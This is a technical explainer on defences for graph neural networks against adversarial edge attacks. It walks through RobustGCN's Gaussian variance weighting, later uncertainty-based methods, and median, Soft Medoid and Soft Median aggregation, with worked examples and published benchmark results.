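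Nettack's edges always joined nodes with different predicted classes, even on the heterophilous graphs FB100 and Snap Patents, but a defender would struggle to use this to find them. The predictions came from a GCN trained on the clean graph, which a defender against poisoning doesn't have, and that GCN misclassified nearly three-quarters of the nodes on Snap Patents. Even perfect predictions would not help on Snap Patents, because most of its genuine edges also join nodes of different classes.

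## RobustGCN: Gaussian representations and variance-based weights

RobustGCN gives every node its own uncertainty, and a node with high uncertainty has less influence on all of its neighbours, whereas GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard compare the two nodes joined by an edge. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) introduced RobustGCN in *Robust Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* and, as far as they knew, were the first to try to make GCNs robust.

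RobustGCN is based on the idea that an attacker's changes usually look abnormal, since attackers tend to connect nodes from different communities. An ordinary GCN represents a node as a list of numbers, with no way to mark anything as unusual. RobustGCN represents each node as a Gaussian (normal) distribution with a mean and a variance, in the hope that the variance will absorb the effect of the attack.

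Before RobustGCN, *Deep Gaussian Embedding of Graphs* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2017) had learned a Gaussian representation of each node without labels, and found that the uncertainty could be used to estimate how diverse a node's neighbourhood was. RobustGCN trains its variances differently, so this finding does not necessarily apply to it.

### Means and variances from a node's own features

In layer $l$, node $i$ has the representation

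$$h_i^{(l)} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_i^{(l)},\ \text{diag}(\sigma_i^{(l)})\right),$$

where $\mu_i$ is a list of means and $\sigma_i$ is a list of variances, one for each entry. Here $\sigma$ stands for a variance, and $\rho$ replaces it as the symbol for the nonlinear function.

The input features are fixed numbers, so the first layer has to produce the distributions. It computes

$$M^{(1)} = \rho\left(X W_\mu^{(0)}\right), \qquad \Sigma^{(1)} = \rho\left(X W_\sigma^{(0)}\right).$$

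Row $i$ of $M^{(1)}$ holds the means of node $i$, and row $i$ of $\Sigma^{(1)}$ holds its variances. For the means, $\rho$ is ELU, a variant of ReLU that allows negative outputs. For the variances, $\rho$ is ReLU, because a variance cannot be negative. Neither formula uses the adjacency matrix, so a node's first means and variances depend only on its own features and two weight matrices shared by all nodes.

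### Averaging distributions

The next layers average these distributions over each neighbourhood, using a standard rule. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are independent Gaussians with means $\mu_i$ and variances $\sigma_i$, and $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are fixed numbers, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^n w_i x_i \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\sum_{i=1}^n w_i \mu_i,\ \text{diag}\left(\sum_{i=1}^n w_i^2 \sigma_i\right)\right).$$

The variance of a weighted average depends on the squares of the weights, so averaging reduces variance. The plain mean of two independent Gaussians with variance 1 has variance 0.5, and the mean of ten has variance 0.1.

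The rule requires the hidden representations of all nodes to be independent. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues assume this, explaining in a footnote that it keeps the calculation tractable. The assumption causes no problem while each representation depends on only one node's features. After one round of averaging it is false, because the representations of two nodes with a common neighbour share part of their randomness.

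Before averaging, RobustGCN reduces the influence of uncertain neighbours. Node $j$ gets the weight

$$\alpha_j^{(l)} = \exp\left(-\gamma\, \sigma_j^{(l)}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is a setting that controls how strongly variance matters. With $\gamma = 1$, a variance of 0 gives a weight of 1, a variance of 0.5 gives 0.61, and a variance of 2 gives 0.14. The formula applies to each entry separately, so a neighbour may count almost fully in one entry and hardly at all in another.

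The complete layer is

$$\mu_i^{(l+1)} = \rho\left(\sum_{j \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i \tilde d_j}}\left(\mu_j^{(l)} \odot \alpha_j^{(l)}\right) W_\mu^{(l)}\right),$$

$$\sigma_i^{(l+1)} = \rho\left(\sum_{j \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} \frac{1}{\tilde d_i \tilde d_j}\left(\sigma_j^{(l)} \odot \alpha_j^{(l)} \odot \alpha_j^{(l)}\right) W_\sigma^{(l)}\right),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The line for the means is the GCN layer with the extra factor $\alpha_j$. The line for the variances has the squares of the same weights, as the rule requires.

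Once the learned matrices are applied, the variances no longer follow the rule. A Gaussian that passes through a nonlinear function is no longer Gaussian, and Zhu, Zhang and colleagues considered the exact calculation intractable. Instead, they apply one matrix and nonlinear function to the means and another to the variances. The resulting $\sigma_i^{(l+1)}$ is better understood as a second set of learned numbers, which the model uses to weight nodes and add noise, because it is not the variance that the transformed mean would have.

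The cost grows linearly with the numbers of nodes and edges, as it does for a GCN.

### Sampling and the loss

After the last layer, the model draws a sample $z_i$ from each node's distribution and applies a softmax to get class probabilities. Gradients can't pass through a random draw directly, so the model draws $\epsilon$ from a standard Gaussian and computes

$$z_i = \mu_i^{(L)} + \epsilon \odot \sqrt{\sigma_i^{(L)}}.$$

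Once $\epsilon$ is fixed, the loss is an ordinary function of the means and variances.

A large variance in the last layer makes the prediction noisy. Suppose two classes have mean scores of 1.0 and 0.8. The second class scores higher in about 8% of draws if both scores have variance 0.01, and in about a third if both have variance 0.1.

The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{cls} + \beta_1 \sum_{i} \text{KL}\left(\mathcal{N}(\mu_i^{(1)}, \text{diag}(\sigma_i^{(1)}))\ \|\ \mathcal{N}(0, I)\right) + \beta_2\left(\|W_\mu^{(0)}\|_2^2 + \|W_\sigma^{(0)}\|_2^2\right).$$

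The first part is the usual cross-entropy on the labelled nodes, and the last keeps the first layer's weights small. The middle part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For a single entry with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma$ it equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma + \mu^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma\right),$$

which is zero only when the mean is 0 and the variance is 1. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues include it to make sure that the first layer's outputs behave like Gaussian distributions. It also stops the variances from collapsing to zero, which would turn off both the noise and the weighting. But it has to stay weak. If it dominated, every node would have variance 1 and weight 0.37, and the weights would no longer tell nodes apart. The experiments set both $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ to 0.0005.

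RobustGCN learns its variances mainly from the classification loss, and no part of the loss identifies the nodes an attacker has used. A higher variance lowers a node's weight, so training tends to raise the variance of nodes whose features would mislead the prediction for a labelled neighbour. On a citation graph, a paper's variance therefore reflects how useful its words are for classifying the papers around it.

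### The node under attack

In the running example, the target and its four genuine neighbours have the value 0, and the $k$ attacking neighbours have the value 10.

With $\gamma = 1$ and no learned matrices, an attacking neighbour with variance 0.1 has weight $e^{-0.1} = 0.905$ and adds $10 \times 0.905/6 \approx 1.5$ to the aggregate. With variance 2, its weight is $e^{-2} = 0.135$ and it adds about 0.23. The genuine neighbours add nothing in either case, because their value is 0.

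| Attacking neighbours | Plain mean | Attackers have variance 0.1 | Attackers have variance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 3.39 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 4.52 | 0.68 |

RobustGCN gives excellent protection in the last column and almost none in the one before it. Even the small improvement there overstates the protection, because if every node in the graph has variance 0.1, all the values shrink by the same factor and the classifier learns the smaller scale. The weights only help if attacking neighbours have higher variances than genuine ones.

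Unlike GNNGuard, RobustGCN also doesn't rescale the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the values are reversed, so that the target and its genuine neighbours have the value 10 and the attacking neighbour has 0. With variance 0.1 for the genuine nodes, the aggregate is 9.05 before the attack and 7.54 afterwards. It falls because the division by degree still counts the attacking node, and the attacker's variance makes no difference because its value is 0. In a real model the representation has many entries, and shrinking them all by the same factor affects the model's confidence more than its choice of class.

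### What the variances respond to

The weight $\alpha_j$ depends on the variance of node $j$ but not on the node that receives the message. A neighbour therefore has the same weight whether or not it resembles the target. This is the main difference from GNNGuard, where a paper on learning theory can have a large weight for other papers on learning theory and a small weight for a paper on neural networks.

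An attacker who can only change edges has to use existing nodes, which are not themselves suspicious. The most useful one might be a typical paper on another topic, with clear and informative features, to which the model is likely to give a low variance. *DeepRobust* (2020), the paper for a software library of attacks and defences, summarises RobustGCN's assumption as being that adversarial nodes may have high prediction uncertainty. An added edge does not imply that the node at its other end has high uncertainty. If the model did give that node a high variance, the node would also lose influence over its genuine neighbours.

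The variances don't measure disagreement within a neighbourhood either. In the running example, suppose all nodes have variance 0.1. Before the attack, the aggregate has variance

$$\frac{5 \times 0.1 \times 0.905^2}{5^2} = 0.0164.$$

With one attacking neighbour, it is

$$\frac{6 \times 0.1 \times 0.905^2}{6^2} = 0.0136.$$

The variance falls, although the new value contradicts the other five. The six values (five zeros and a 10) have a variance of 13.9, but the formula doesn't use these values. It treats the neighbours as random quantities with known variances, so averaging more of them lowers the variance of the average. If the attacking neighbour has variance 2, the aggregate's variance falls further, to 0.0124, because the squared weight almost removes that neighbour's contribution.

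The first layer does not use the edges directly. An evasion attack on edges changes neither the features nor the trained weights, so the first-layer variances stay the same. A poisoning attack can change these variances, but only because retraining on the altered graph produces a different matrix $W_\sigma^{(0)}$.

### The rising variances in the original paper

To support the claim that variances absorb attacks, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues plot the average first-layer variance of the nodes that Nettack attacked directly, for zero to ten changed edges per node, on all three of their graphs. The variances rise markedly with the number of changes. According to the published formulas, this rise must come entirely from retraining, but they do not explain how retraining would single out the attacked nodes.

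The released code suggests another explanation. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) found that the original implementation and the DeepRobust library's version agree with each other but differ slightly from the RobustGCN paper. In the code, every layer, including the first, multiplies by the learned matrices, computes the weights $\alpha$, and then averages over neighbours. Edges therefore act directly on the first layer's output, while the KL term applies to the values before averaging, which don't depend on edges.

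In this version, an attack can raise a node's variance through degrees alone. Suppose the target and its four genuine neighbours each have $\tilde d = 5$, all nodes have the same variance, and five attacking neighbours had one edge each before the attack, so that $\tilde d_j = 3$ afterwards. The sum of the factors $1/(\tilde d_i \tilde d_j)$ in the variance formula rises from 0.20 to 0.26, and the target's variance rises by 28%. If the attacking neighbours had fifty edges each beforehand, the variance would instead fall by half. Nettack tends to choose neighbours with few edges, so the chart may partly reflect this preference rather than disagreement between the neighbours and the target.

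The change is also small. The average variances in the chart all lie between 0.14 and 0.26, which correspond to weights of 0.87 and 0.77 when $\gamma = 1$. A node whose variance rose from the bottom of this range to the top would lose only about 11% of its weight.

The chart also shows the variances of the targets, but the prediction for a target depends on the weights of its false neighbours. A higher variance for the target limits how far the damage spreads to other nodes, which was one of the aims of the design, but it doesn't protect the target itself. The target is part of its own average, so a higher variance reduces the weight of its own features, which the attacker has not touched.

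Other implementations also differ. In GreatX, an open-source library of graph attacks and defences, the KL term has the wrong sign in front of the variance, so it keeps falling as the variance grows instead of reaching its minimum at a variance of 1. The library also doesn't pass the user's value of $\gamma$ to the first layer. In the layer code of the related library GraphWar, the default is 1, so setting $\gamma$ to zero would not turn off the weights there. Results for "RobustGCN" may therefore depend on the implementation used.

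### The 2019 experiments

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tested RobustGCN on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. They trained on 20 labelled nodes per class, used 500 more labels for validation, tested on 1,000 nodes and averaged the results over 10 runs. The baselines, neither of which is a defence, were the GCN and the graph attention network (GAT), which learns a weight for each edge from the features of the two nodes it connects. All models had two layers, and RobustGCN had 16 means and 16 variances per node to match the GCN's 32 hidden units.

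| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.5% | 70.9% | 79.0% |
| GAT | 83.0% | 72.5% | 79.0% |
| RobustGCN | 82.8% | 71.2% | 79.1% |

These are accuracies on the clean graphs. RobustGCN was at least as accurate as the GCN, and its lead of 1.3 points on Cora is larger than the variation between runs (0.5 to 0.6 points). GAT was slightly more accurate than RobustGCN on Cora and clearly more accurate on Citeseer.

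They knew of no publicly available untargeted attack, so they added random edges before training, numbering from 10% to 100% of the genuine edges. RobustGCN had the highest accuracy of the three models on every graph, and GAT's accuracy fell fastest. Random edges are a weak attack because they are not chosen to mislead the model, although doubling Cora's edges this way lowers its homophily ratio from 0.80 to about 0.47.

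The targeted attacks were RL-S2V and Nettack. RL-S2V is an evasion attack that uses reinforcement learning to choose which of the target's own edges to change. Nettack poisoned the graph, changing the target's own edges in one test and only other nodes' edges in another. RobustGCN again did better than both baselines in every comparison, with up to ten changes per target. When Nettack changed the target's own edges, however, the accuracy of all three models fell so quickly that the charts stop at five changes.

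The targets were test nodes with more than ten neighbours or, on Pubmed, a random tenth of these. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues chose them because high-degree nodes tend to be more valuable. Such nodes are also the hardest to attack, so the results are little evidence about the many nodes with three or four neighbours. Ngo and colleagues instead include the ten highest-degree and the ten lowest-degree nodes among their 50 targets.

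RobustGCN's lead under RL-S2V is hard to attribute to its variances. RL-S2V changes edges only after training, and the first layer in the published formulas ignores edges, so the attack leaves every first-layer variance unchanged. Fixed differences in weight between nodes could still help, as could the noise and the KL term during training. The number of averaging steps may also matter. Under the published formulas, a two-layer RobustGCN averages over neighbours once, whereas a two-layer GCN does so twice. A false neighbour's own neighbours would then not affect the target in RobustGCN. The released code averages twice, so it would not have this advantage. The experiments don't separate these possibilities.

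Zhu, Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of the weights in one experiment on Cora, where they compared $\gamma = 0$, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 while adding random edges, up to 50% of the original number. Setting $\gamma$ to zero keeps the Gaussian representations but gives every neighbour its ordinary GCN weight. All the positive values gave higher accuracy than zero, and the gap grew with the number of added edges. Too large a value lowered accuracy, probably because it also blocked messages along genuine edges. The weights therefore help against random edges, but the paper includes no such comparison for Nettack or RL-S2V.

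All of these attacks also chose their edges without regard to RobustGCN. When Mujkanovic and colleagues used adaptive attacks on seven defences, including RobustGCN, all seven lost a large part of their reported gains. Even under ordinary Nettack attacks, RobustGCN did slightly worse than an undefended GCN on Cora in Zhang and Zitnik's later tests, although it beat the GCN on the other three graphs.

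### The role of homophily

RobustGCN has no similarity test, so it doesn't need linked nodes to have similar features and never removes a genuine edge for joining different classes. It therefore avoids one weakness of GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard on graphs like Snap Patents, where most genuine edges join different classes. It could also run on Polblogs, whose identity vectors would give each blog its own freely learned variances.

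But the model still depends on homophily in two ways. It is motivated by the assumption that edges between communities are abnormal, which is false on a graph like FB100. And after applying the weights, it takes the same degree-weighted average as a GCN, so if all neighbours have similar variances, the result is ordinary graph smoothing.

The 2019 experiments can't show how much this matters, because all three graphs are strongly homophilous. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues listed experiments beyond citation networks as future work.

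### Other defences based on uncertainty

Later work kept the idea of using uncertainty but often changed its source. In *Uncertainty-Matching Graph Neural Networks to Defend Against Poisoning Attacks*, Shanthamallu, Thiagarajan and Spanias (2020) object that RobustGCN depends on the choice of the standard Gaussian in the KL term and that its variances are uncalibrated, so a high variance need not go with a high error rate. They saw only marginal improvements over a GCN in practice.

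Their own method, UM-GNN, trains a GCN together with a second network that sees only the features. The GCN makes several predictions for each node with random parts of the network switched off, and the entropy of the averaged prediction measures its uncertainty. The second network learns to match the GCN's predictions. The training weights were meant to favour predictions the GCN is sure of, but as published they simplify to a quantity proportional to one plus the uncertainty, so they favour the uncertain ones. Only the second network is used to classify nodes after training, so evasion attacks on edges cannot affect its predictions. Under Metattack, with up to 10% of the edges altered, UM-GNN was 3 to 5 points more accurate than the GCN, GAT and RobustGCN.

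*Uncertainty-aware Attention Graph Neural Network for Defending Adversarial Attacks* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) criticises RobustGCN for ignoring uncertainty that comes from the edges. Its method, UAG, trains a network to predict how many different classes occur near a node, and lowers the weight of an edge if either end has a high count. In the paper's tests, RobustGCN clearly beat the GCN and GAT under random edges on Cora and Citeseer. RobustGCN lost much of its accuracy under DICE, an attack that deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them, while UAG lost less. UAG learns the class counts from labelled nodes in the clean graph, which a defender against poisoning may not have. On a heterophilous graph, many nodes would have a high count without any attack.

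Uncertainty weights are also used outside defence. Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Graph Structure Learning*, use them to learn a better graph from the data. They reduce the weight of messages from nodes whose predicted class probabilities have high entropy, but leave messages to those nodes unchanged. Each receiving node has its own learned uncertainty threshold. This raised performance by 2.07% on average over seven datasets. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Generalizable GNN Fine-Tuning via Uncertainty-aware Adapter Learning*, add small Gaussian modules to a pre-trained graph neural network and give the same reason as RobustGCN, that the variances will absorb noise in the graph. In these modules, too, the variances come from the node's own input to the layer.

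*Hierarchical Uncertainty-Aware Graph Neural Network* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2025) does measure disagreement, since a node's uncertainty depends on the average squared distance between its representation and those of its neighbours. The weight of a neighbour combines a learned comparison of the two nodes with a factor $\exp(-u_j)$, where $u_j$ is the neighbour's uncertainty. In the running example, one attacking neighbour raises the target's average squared distance from 0 to 20. The attacking node's average rises from 0 to 50 if it had one agreeing neighbour before the attack, but only to about 2 if it had fifty. An attacker could therefore keep a false neighbour's uncertainty low by choosing a node with many agreeing neighbours.

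## Medians and medoids in place of the mean

RobustGCN gives a neighbour less weight if that neighbour's own variance is high, whether or not it disagrees with the others. Medians and medoids instead limit the influence of neighbours that disagree with the rest. They replace the mean with a central value, which a few false neighbours can barely move as long as most neighbours agree. The idea comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay reliable when some of the data are badly wrong.

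### The breakdown point

In the running example, the target and its four genuine neighbours have the value 0. If a single attacking neighbour has the value $p$, the plain mean is $p/6$, which grows without limit as $p$ grows. A GCN's weighted sum has the same weakness, because each neighbour's weight is positive and doesn't depend on the neighbour's value.

The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad inputs that can move an aggregate arbitrarily far. For a mean of $n$ values it is $1/n$. The best possible breakdown point is one half, because once the bad values outnumber the good ones, nothing in the values shows which group is genuine.

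With a breakdown point of one half, the result stays within a finite distance of the clean result while fewer than half of the inputs are bad. That distance may still be large, and the predicted class may change. An attacker who can only change edges has to use the values of existing nodes, which are never infinite. The breakdown point is therefore a worst-case measure, and experiments are needed to determine how much it matters in practice.

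In *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) tested a trained GCN against every possible change to a single edge of every node. On Cora, adding one edge could change the predicted class of 79.6% of nodes, while deleting one could change only 14.3%. On Citeseer the figures were 84.7% and 13.8%. One of the Cora nodes whose prediction changed had a degree of 12 and a two-step neighbourhood entirely of its own class. The rates for added edges are far above the 26% to 33% that Ngo and colleagues measured with published attacks on Cora, partly because an exhaustive search always finds the most harmful edge.

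### The median and the trimmed mean

The simplest replacement for the mean is the coordinate-wise median. For each entry of the representation, the model sorts the values of the node and its neighbours and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if there is an even number of values.

In the running example, the median is 0 with up to four attacking neighbours. At $k = 5$ there are five values of 0 and five of 10, so the median is 5. From $k = 6$ the median is 10, whereas the mean at $k = 6$ is only 5.45. The attack therefore has no effect on the median while the attacking values are a minority, but determines it completely once they are a majority.

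The trimmed mean discards a share $\alpha$ of the values at each end and averages the rest. With the values sorted and $m = \lfloor \alpha n \rfloor$, it is

$$a = \frac{1}{n-2m}\sum_{u=m+1}^{n-m} h_{(u)},$$

and its breakdown point is $(m+1)/n$. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.45$. For ten values or fewer, this leaves only the middle one or two, so the trimmed mean is then identical to the median. Most nodes in citation graphs have fewer than ten neighbours, which explains why the two methods performed almost equally well.

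Both kept their accuracy on clean graphs. On Cora, the median reached 87.0%, the trimmed mean 87.2% and the GCN 86.6%. Chen and colleagues trained each model on the clean graph, then used Nettack to attack 1,000 random test nodes, changing one to five edges per node. They combined the five accuracies into one score, in which the accuracy at five changes counts five times as much as the accuracy at one. The table shows this score as a percentage of its maximum, for attacks on the target's own edges.

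| Graph | GCN | RobustGCN | GCN-Jaccard | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 14% | 19% | 26% | 30% | 31% |
| Cora-ML | 20% | 20% | 29% | 37% | 38% |
| Citeseer | 13% | 13% | 21% | 24% | 24% |
| Pubmed | 8% | 10% | 14% | 25% | 25% |

The median and trimmed mean ranked first on every graph, but they still misclassified most of the attacked nodes at the larger attack budgets. When Nettack changed only other nodes' edges, the median scored 77% on Cora, compared with 63% for the GCN.

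### The medoid and the Soft Medoid

The coordinate-wise median treats each entry separately, so it can combine entries from different neighbours into a representation that no node has. The medoid is always one of the inputs. It is the input with the smallest total distance to all the others:

$$t_{\text{Medoid}}(X) = \arg\min_{y \in X} \sum_{j=1}^n \|x_j - y\|.$$

Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, built a defence on the medoid. Choosing a single input makes training harder, because only the chosen neighbour receives a gradient, and it also ignores the information in the others. They therefore introduced the Soft Medoid, a weighted average in which central inputs get large weights:

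$$t_{\text{SM}}(X) = \sum_{i=1}^n s_i x_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_j \|x_j - x_i\|\right)}{\sum_q \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_j \|x_j - x_q\|\right)}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how concentrated the weights are around the centre. As $T$ approaches 0, all the weight goes to the medoid. As $T$ grows, the weights become equal and the result approaches the plain mean.

In the running example, a genuine value is at distance 10 from each of the $k$ attacking values, so its total distance is $10k$, while an attacking value has a total distance of $5 \times 10 = 50$. The weight of an attacking value relative to a genuine one is therefore $e^{-(50-10k)/T}$, which is below 1 whenever $k < 5$. With $T = 20$ and one attacking neighbour, this ratio is $e^{-2} = 0.135$ and the aggregate is 0.26.

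The same calculation shows why the Soft Medoid has a breakdown point of one half at any finite temperature. If the attacking values are at $p$ instead of 10, the ratio is $e^{-(5-k)p/T}$. For $k < 5$, it shrinks exponentially as $p$ grows, which more than cancels the growth of $p$, so the attacking values' contribution to the average tends to zero.

A moderate value of $p$ can still do harm, even though the error is bounded. With $T = 20$ and four attacking neighbours, the aggregate rises to at most 4.7, when $p$ is about 25, and then falls back towards 0. The mean would be $4p/9$, which has no upper limit. An aggregate of 4.7 would still change the prediction if the classifier assigns every value above 3 to the other class.

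A GCN also weights neighbours by degree. The Soft Medoid keeps these weights: it multiplies each $s_i$ by the GCN weight and counts distances to heavily weighted neighbours more. The guarantee then requires the false neighbours to have less total weight than the genuine ones, including the node itself. If the genuine neighbours each have four edges, four attacking neighbours that had one edge each before the attack are enough to break this condition. If they had fifty edges each, the attacker would need fifteen.

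### The Soft Median

The Soft Medoid needs the distance between every pair of neighbours, so its cost grows with the square of the neighbourhood's size. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler and colleagues replaced it with the Soft Median, which measures only each neighbour's distance $c_i$ from the coordinate-wise median $\bar{x}$:

$$s = \text{softmax}\left(-\frac{c}{T\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad c_i = \|\bar{x} - x_i\|.$$

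Here $d$ is the number of entries in a representation. The amount of computation grows linearly with the number of neighbours, and the breakdown point is still one half. The table shows all of these aggregates for the running example, with temperatures chosen so that the two soft versions agree at $k = 1$.

| Attacking neighbours | Plain mean | Median | Soft Medoid, $T = 20$ | Soft Median, $T = 5$ |
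|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 0 | 1.81 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4.44 | 0 | 3.27 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 6 | 5.45 | 10.00 | 6.64 | 8.99 |

The Soft Medoid becomes gradually less robust as attackers are added, because each new attacker brings the other attackers closer to the centre. The Soft Median stays robust until the median itself moves. Lower temperatures would bring the results of both closer to those in the median column.

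### Nodes with few neighbours

None of these aggregates can protect a node with very few neighbours. A node with one genuine neighbour has two genuine values, counting its own. The median withstands one false edge, but two produce a tie and three decide the result. If the genuine neighbour is a paper on another topic, the values are tied before the attack, and a single false edge decides the result. Such nodes are common, since the average node has 3.5 neighbours in Citeseer and 5.7 in Cora-ML.

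In many targeted tests, the attacker can make as many changes as the target has neighbours. A node with $d$ neighbours has $d + 1$ genuine values, counting its own, so $d$ false edges leave the attacker one value short of a tie if all the genuine values agree. If one genuine neighbour's value matches the false ones instead, the attacker has a majority.

Geisler and colleagues therefore combined the Soft Medoid with graph diffusion convolution (GDC), from Klicpera, Weißenberger and Günnemann (2019), in *Diffusion Improves Graph Learning*. GDC replaces the adjacency matrix with

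$$S = \sum_{r=0}^{\infty} q(1-q)^r P^r, \qquad P = AD^{-1},$$

where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees and $P$ describes a walk that moves to a random neighbour at each step. The walk stops with probability $q$ before each step, so the entries of $S$ are the probabilities of where it ends. This is known as personalised PageRank. With $q = 0.15$, a walk takes 5.7 steps on average. GDC keeps the largest entries for each node, 64 in most of these experiments, so a node with three neighbours can aggregate over dozens.

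Diffusion alone does not reduce the attacker's share of the weight. Suppose a target has one genuine neighbour and two false ones. A walk takes at least one step with probability 0.85, and two-thirds of first steps go to a false neighbour. If we ignore walks that return, about 57% of the weight is on the attacker's side, so two false edges are still enough to give the attacker a majority.

Diffusion seems to help by giving the estimator more points to compare. Geisler and colleagues suggest that a robust estimator is poor at separating genuine inputs from outliers when it has only a few inputs. In their tests, a Soft Medoid without diffusion did better as node degree increased, and diffusion without a Soft Medoid added almost nothing. The later Soft Median would also lose much of its robustness without diffusion.

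### The Soft Medoid experiments

Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann tested two-layer models on Cora-ML, Citeseer and Pubmed, with 20 training labels per class and three random seeds. Their main results are certificates, guarantees that hold for every attack within a given budget.

The certificates come from randomised smoothing. Each trained model classified the nodes in 10,000 randomly altered copies of the graph, and each node received its most common prediction. In the main setting, each existing edge was deleted with probability 0.4 and each missing edge was added with probability 0.001, which on Cora-ML gives a node about 2.8 random new neighbours. If the winning class is far enough ahead, a theorem guarantees at the 5% significance level that no attack with a certain number of edge changes can change the winner. The certificate applies to this vote, not to the underlying model.

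The accumulated certificate is the sum, over all budgets above zero, of the share of nodes that are correctly classified and certified at each budget. For added edges alone, this equals the average number of added edges that a node provably withstands, counting misclassified nodes as zero. The table gives the results for Cora-ML.

| Model | Certificate, added edges | Certificate, deleted edges | Clean accuracy |
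|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.21 | 4.42 | 82.3% |
| GCN with diffusion | 0.20 | 4.33 | 83.5% |
| GCN-Jaccard | 0.01 | 4.39 | 77.5% |
| RobustGCN | 0.12 | 3.99 | 79.3% |
| Median with diffusion | 0.32 | 4.61 | 80.1% |
| Medoid with diffusion | 0.51 | 4.62 | 72.4% |
| Soft Medoid with diffusion, $T = 1$ | 0.52 | 4.71 | 82.3% |
| Soft Medoid with diffusion, $T = 0.2$ | 0.66 | 4.91 | 77.0% |

At $T = 1$, the Soft Medoid matches the certificates of the hard medoid and is about ten points more accurate on the clean graph. At $T = 0.2$, where robustness peaked, it is about five points less accurate than the GCN. Even the undefended GCN withstands more than four edge deletions per node, so deletion was not a serious threat.

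The headline gain of up to 550% is for added edges on Citeseer, where the certificate rose from 0.11 for the GCN to 0.60 for the Soft Medoid at $T = 0.2$. That is about 5.5 times as high, an increase of about 450%, which is the figure in the paper's conclusion. Even with the Soft Medoid, the average node provably withstands less than one added edge. For low-degree nodes, the gain over a GCN was up to a factor of eight.

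The Soft Medoid also improved accuracy under actual attacks. PGD and Nettack altered the graph after training. PGD, with a budget of 25% of the edges, lowered accuracy on Cora-ML to 61.9% for the GCN and 71.9% for the Soft Medoid with $T = 0.2$. Nettack failed to change the prediction for 62% of its targets with the Soft Medoid and 18% with the GCN. GNN-SVD did slightly better against Nettack, at 64%. It also did better under Metattack, which altered 25% of the edges before training, with an accuracy of 49.6% compared with 47.4% for the Soft Medoid. All the attacks were computed against an undefended GCN, so these are weak tests.

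At $T = 0.2$, the Soft Medoid protected better than the GCN against false edges but worse against altered features. On Cora-ML, its accumulated certificate for changes to node features was 2.90, compared with 5.73 for the GCN. Normalising the weights differently, with $T = 10$, raised the feature certificate to 7.15, but the certificate for added edges was then only half the GCN's.

### The Soft Median on large graphs

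The Soft Median matches the Soft Medoid on small graphs and needs less computation. In the certificate test on Cora-ML, it scored 0.66 for added edges with a clean accuracy of 83.3%. When PR-BCD altered 10% of the edges, using an undefended GCN to choose them, the Soft Median kept 75.2% accuracy, the Soft Medoid 76.1% and the GCN 64.5%.

For larger graphs, Geisler and colleagues used the Soft Median in PPRGo, a network that processes each node's features separately and then aggregates once, with personalised PageRank weights. The table gives accuracy after the same kind of attack on the citation graph ogbn-arxiv (169,343 nodes) and on Products (2.4 million nodes).

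| Model | ogbn-arxiv, clean | ogbn-arxiv, attacked | Products, clean | Products, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 70.6% | 23.5% | 75.1% | 46.5% |
| PPRGo | 69.9% | 50.7% | 75.7% | 67.2% |
| PPRGo with Soft Median | 68.4% | 56.7% | 74.9% | 69.5% |

Most of the improvement over the GCN comes from PPRGo itself. The Soft Median adds six points on ogbn-arxiv and about two on Products. Its contribution is much clearer when the attacker targets single nodes. On Papers 100M, a graph of 111 million nodes, when the attacker could change a quarter as many edges as the target node had, the attack changed the prediction for 92.5% of targets with plain PPRGo and 32.5% with the Soft Median.

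The Soft Median gives weaker protection against an untargeted attack optimised to defeat it, which lowered its accuracy on Cora-ML to 69.0% at the 10% budget. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023) found that larger adaptive attacks on single nodes reduce its accuracy below that of an MLP.

### What the neighbours must have in common

Median aggregation requires most of a node's neighbours to have similar values, and those values must help the classifier. They need not match the node's own class, so this is a weaker assumption than homophily.

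In the first case, every neighbour belongs to one other class. The target has the value 0 and its four genuine neighbours have the value 10, so the median is 10. If nodes of the other class link only to nodes with the value 0, the classifier can learn that an aggregate of 10 indicates the target's class. The median also protects this signal, but less well than in the homophilous example. The attacker adds neighbours with the value 0, and the target's own value is also 0, so three false edges produce a tie and four change the result, compared with five and six in the homophilous example. Handling the node's own representation separately would remove this disadvantage, and Zhu and colleagues combine that design with existing defences.

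*Beyond Fixed Depth* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for ordinary averaging. If nearly all of a node's neighbours belong to the opposite class, the node can be classified as well as a homophilous one, provided it has enough neighbours. If it has only one neighbour, the node's own value and the neighbour's cancel out.

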